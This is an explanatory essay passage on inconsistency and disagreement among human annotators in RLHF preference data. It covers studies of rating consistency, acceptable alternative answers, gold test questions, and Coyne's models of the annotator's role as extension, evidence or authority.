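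PluriHarms tested annotators on seven pairs of differently worded prompts, and the researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent. On those three, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximize its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is just as dangerous, but someone who knows little about reactors could mistake it for a question about efficiency. If this annotator did, the 0 reflects missing knowledge, and their view of sabotage may be stable.

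Both datasets also measure consistency in scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator who is generous one day and harsh the next could lower every score by 40 points and still prefer the same response in each pair. The study therefore shows that individual ratings are unstable, but gives less direct evidence about how often annotators would reverse their preferences.

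#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A difference in one direction is more worrying for anyone who averages ratings than independent random error, which would tend to cancel out.

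The result doesn't show which verdicts were better. Removing any group of people changes some close votes, and removing people who give lower ratings will push verdicts towards harm even if those people were right. High ratings may also make a person look consistent, because someone who tries to distinguish degrees of harm has many chances to contradict herself that someone who gives every prompt 100 doesn't have.

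Developers probably can't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting different kinds of people. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a trained reward model, which they describe as an open question. Doing so may matter little when annotators have no real preference. If people choose at random between two greetings, the fitted reward gap will be close to zero, which is correct. Answers that follow the wording or the order of the options are more harmful, because a reward model can learn that pattern.

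### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison also makes people choose even when they would accept both responses. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. If three annotators choose 1957 and one chooses 1963, the scaled model could count 1963 as an error, although the fourth annotator may have a good historical reason for choosing it and may also accept 1957.

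Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Picking one winner per prompt would discard the other acceptable responses. The third response in each set won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence of shared points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons for each judgment are better evidence, because some explained a losing response by local, practical or cultural considerations.

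Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the study doesn't show how much of this variety training would remove. A reward model can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores. But if annotators who accept both regularly pick the more familiar one, training on their comparisons will produce a gap between the scores, and the comparisons won't show that the lower-scoring response was acceptable.

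### What else developers could ask

Developers won't learn why Nora disagrees by collecting more comparisons of the same kind, but they might by asking other questions. The table shows what they could expect to see for each of four possible causes.

| Why Nora chooses short responses | Same question again | Questions with known answers | Her stated reason | With more time or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
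| She reads the buttons backwards | Same choice | Mostly wrong | Praises the long response | Switches once someone explains the buttons |
| She is in a hurry | Same choice if still rushed | Right when the answer is quick to see | May say that short is better | May switch |
| She believes a false claim in the short response | Same choice | Wrong on that topic | May mention the claim | Switches if she accepts the correction |
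| She likes short responses | Same choice | Mostly right | Says she likes them | Same choice |

Asking an annotator the same question twice can reveal random slips and unsettled preferences, but it can't separate the four causes in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it also misses differences in interpretation. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it as "emotionally supportive" will both look reliable.

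**Known answers.** Crowdsourcing researchers used gold questions, whose answers are already known, to catch bad annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to chatbot comparisons. The paper argues that gold questions need clear answers and must look like ordinary ones, so that annotators can't try harder only when they are being tested. Its method selects as gold questions the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets, the reward model agreed with the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain.

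In an experiment with 90 annotators, researchers compared disguised test questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the test questions correctly were more accurate on the other questions than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger when the test questions were disguised. This suggests that disguised questions reveal effort better. They can't show who is right about a disputed pair, and the researchers acknowledge that varied preferences make it hard to tell whether an annotator is fully committed.

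Choosing the test questions with a reward model could again count Nora's taste as error. If the reward model learned from a majority that likes long responses, its most confident predictions may be for pairs that differ greatly in length, and Nora would fail the test for preferring the short one. The paper suggests having human experts filter the selected questions, which would help if they removed pairs that depend on taste. Pairs in which one response contains a factual error or breaks an instruction would make better tests.

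When annotators are paid a bonus for passing a test, adding test questions helps the company only slowly, because annotators can do just enough work to pass. In the paper's model, the company's loss compared with an ideal contract shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would therefore cut the loss by a little more than half.

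A written reason can show what a vote doesn't. "Zuma is the president" exposes a false belief, and "I read this on my phone" suggests a practical need. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to explanations, which are themselves behaviour, so developers must assume that they are honest and accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people fail to notice some of their own biases. If Nora prefers short responses because she is in a hurry, she may sincerely explain that they are better written.

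**Reflection and information.** Developers could give Nora more time, or show her a reliable source on who is president. If she then switches to Ramaphosa, her first vote was probably a mistaken attempt to choose the correct answer. The case is less clear when there is no fact to check. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, researchers gave people arguments about a puzzle of rational choice, and some changed their minds about which answer was rational. Treating the later answer as the real one assumes that the arguments improved their judgment rather than just pressuring them. Developers can also influence the result by choosing what information to show.

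### The annotator's role

Developers could fully explain Nora's choices and still not know how to use them, because that depends on her job. If she votes for a response because she likes short ones, her vote is an error when her job is to apply a company's style guide and a valid answer when her job is to say what she likes. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

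Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can legitimately test Nora against their own labels, overrule her whenever they disagree, and reverse her answers if she consistently gives the opposite of theirs. The designers' view determines who is wrong, so if they prefer short responses, Nora is the accurate annotator and the other three need correcting.

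When annotators serve as evidence, they help the designers find something out, and the treatment of dissent depends on what the designers want to learn. For a factual question, expertise matters more than the number of annotators who agree, and Nora's record on known answers can justify trusting her over the other three, or reversing her votes. If the designers want to learn what the public prefers, her answer is part of the result. If the four annotators are a representative sample, the best estimate is that a quarter of people prefer short responses, and reversing Nora's votes would change that estimate to zero. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the proportions in this case and avoiding gold labels and agreement measures.

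Under the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, so reversing Nora's vote would be like counting a ballot for the other candidate. She can still be outvoted, since majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements, but her vote still counts. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are representative of the population and the developers agree to be bound by their decisions. Few groups of paid annotators meet both conditions. He advises against gold labels here too, though developers could still check that the recorded vote is the one Nora meant to cast.

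Projects often mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, which fits extension. But they also asked candidate annotators about sensitive speech, which Coyne takes as a sign of the evidence role. Bai and colleagues, who trained Anthropic's assistant, mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement, which Coyne classes as the evidence role. He recommends splitting annotation into parts, each with its own role, so that experts could check facts while a representative group judged what is offensive.

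Unclear instructions can also make annotators disagree. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this doesn't tell them whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, though he doesn't test this. Nora may have been saying what she likes while the other three guessed what the company wanted. Asking all four which response they would like to receive, and separately which one fits the company's policy, would show whether they disagree on either question.
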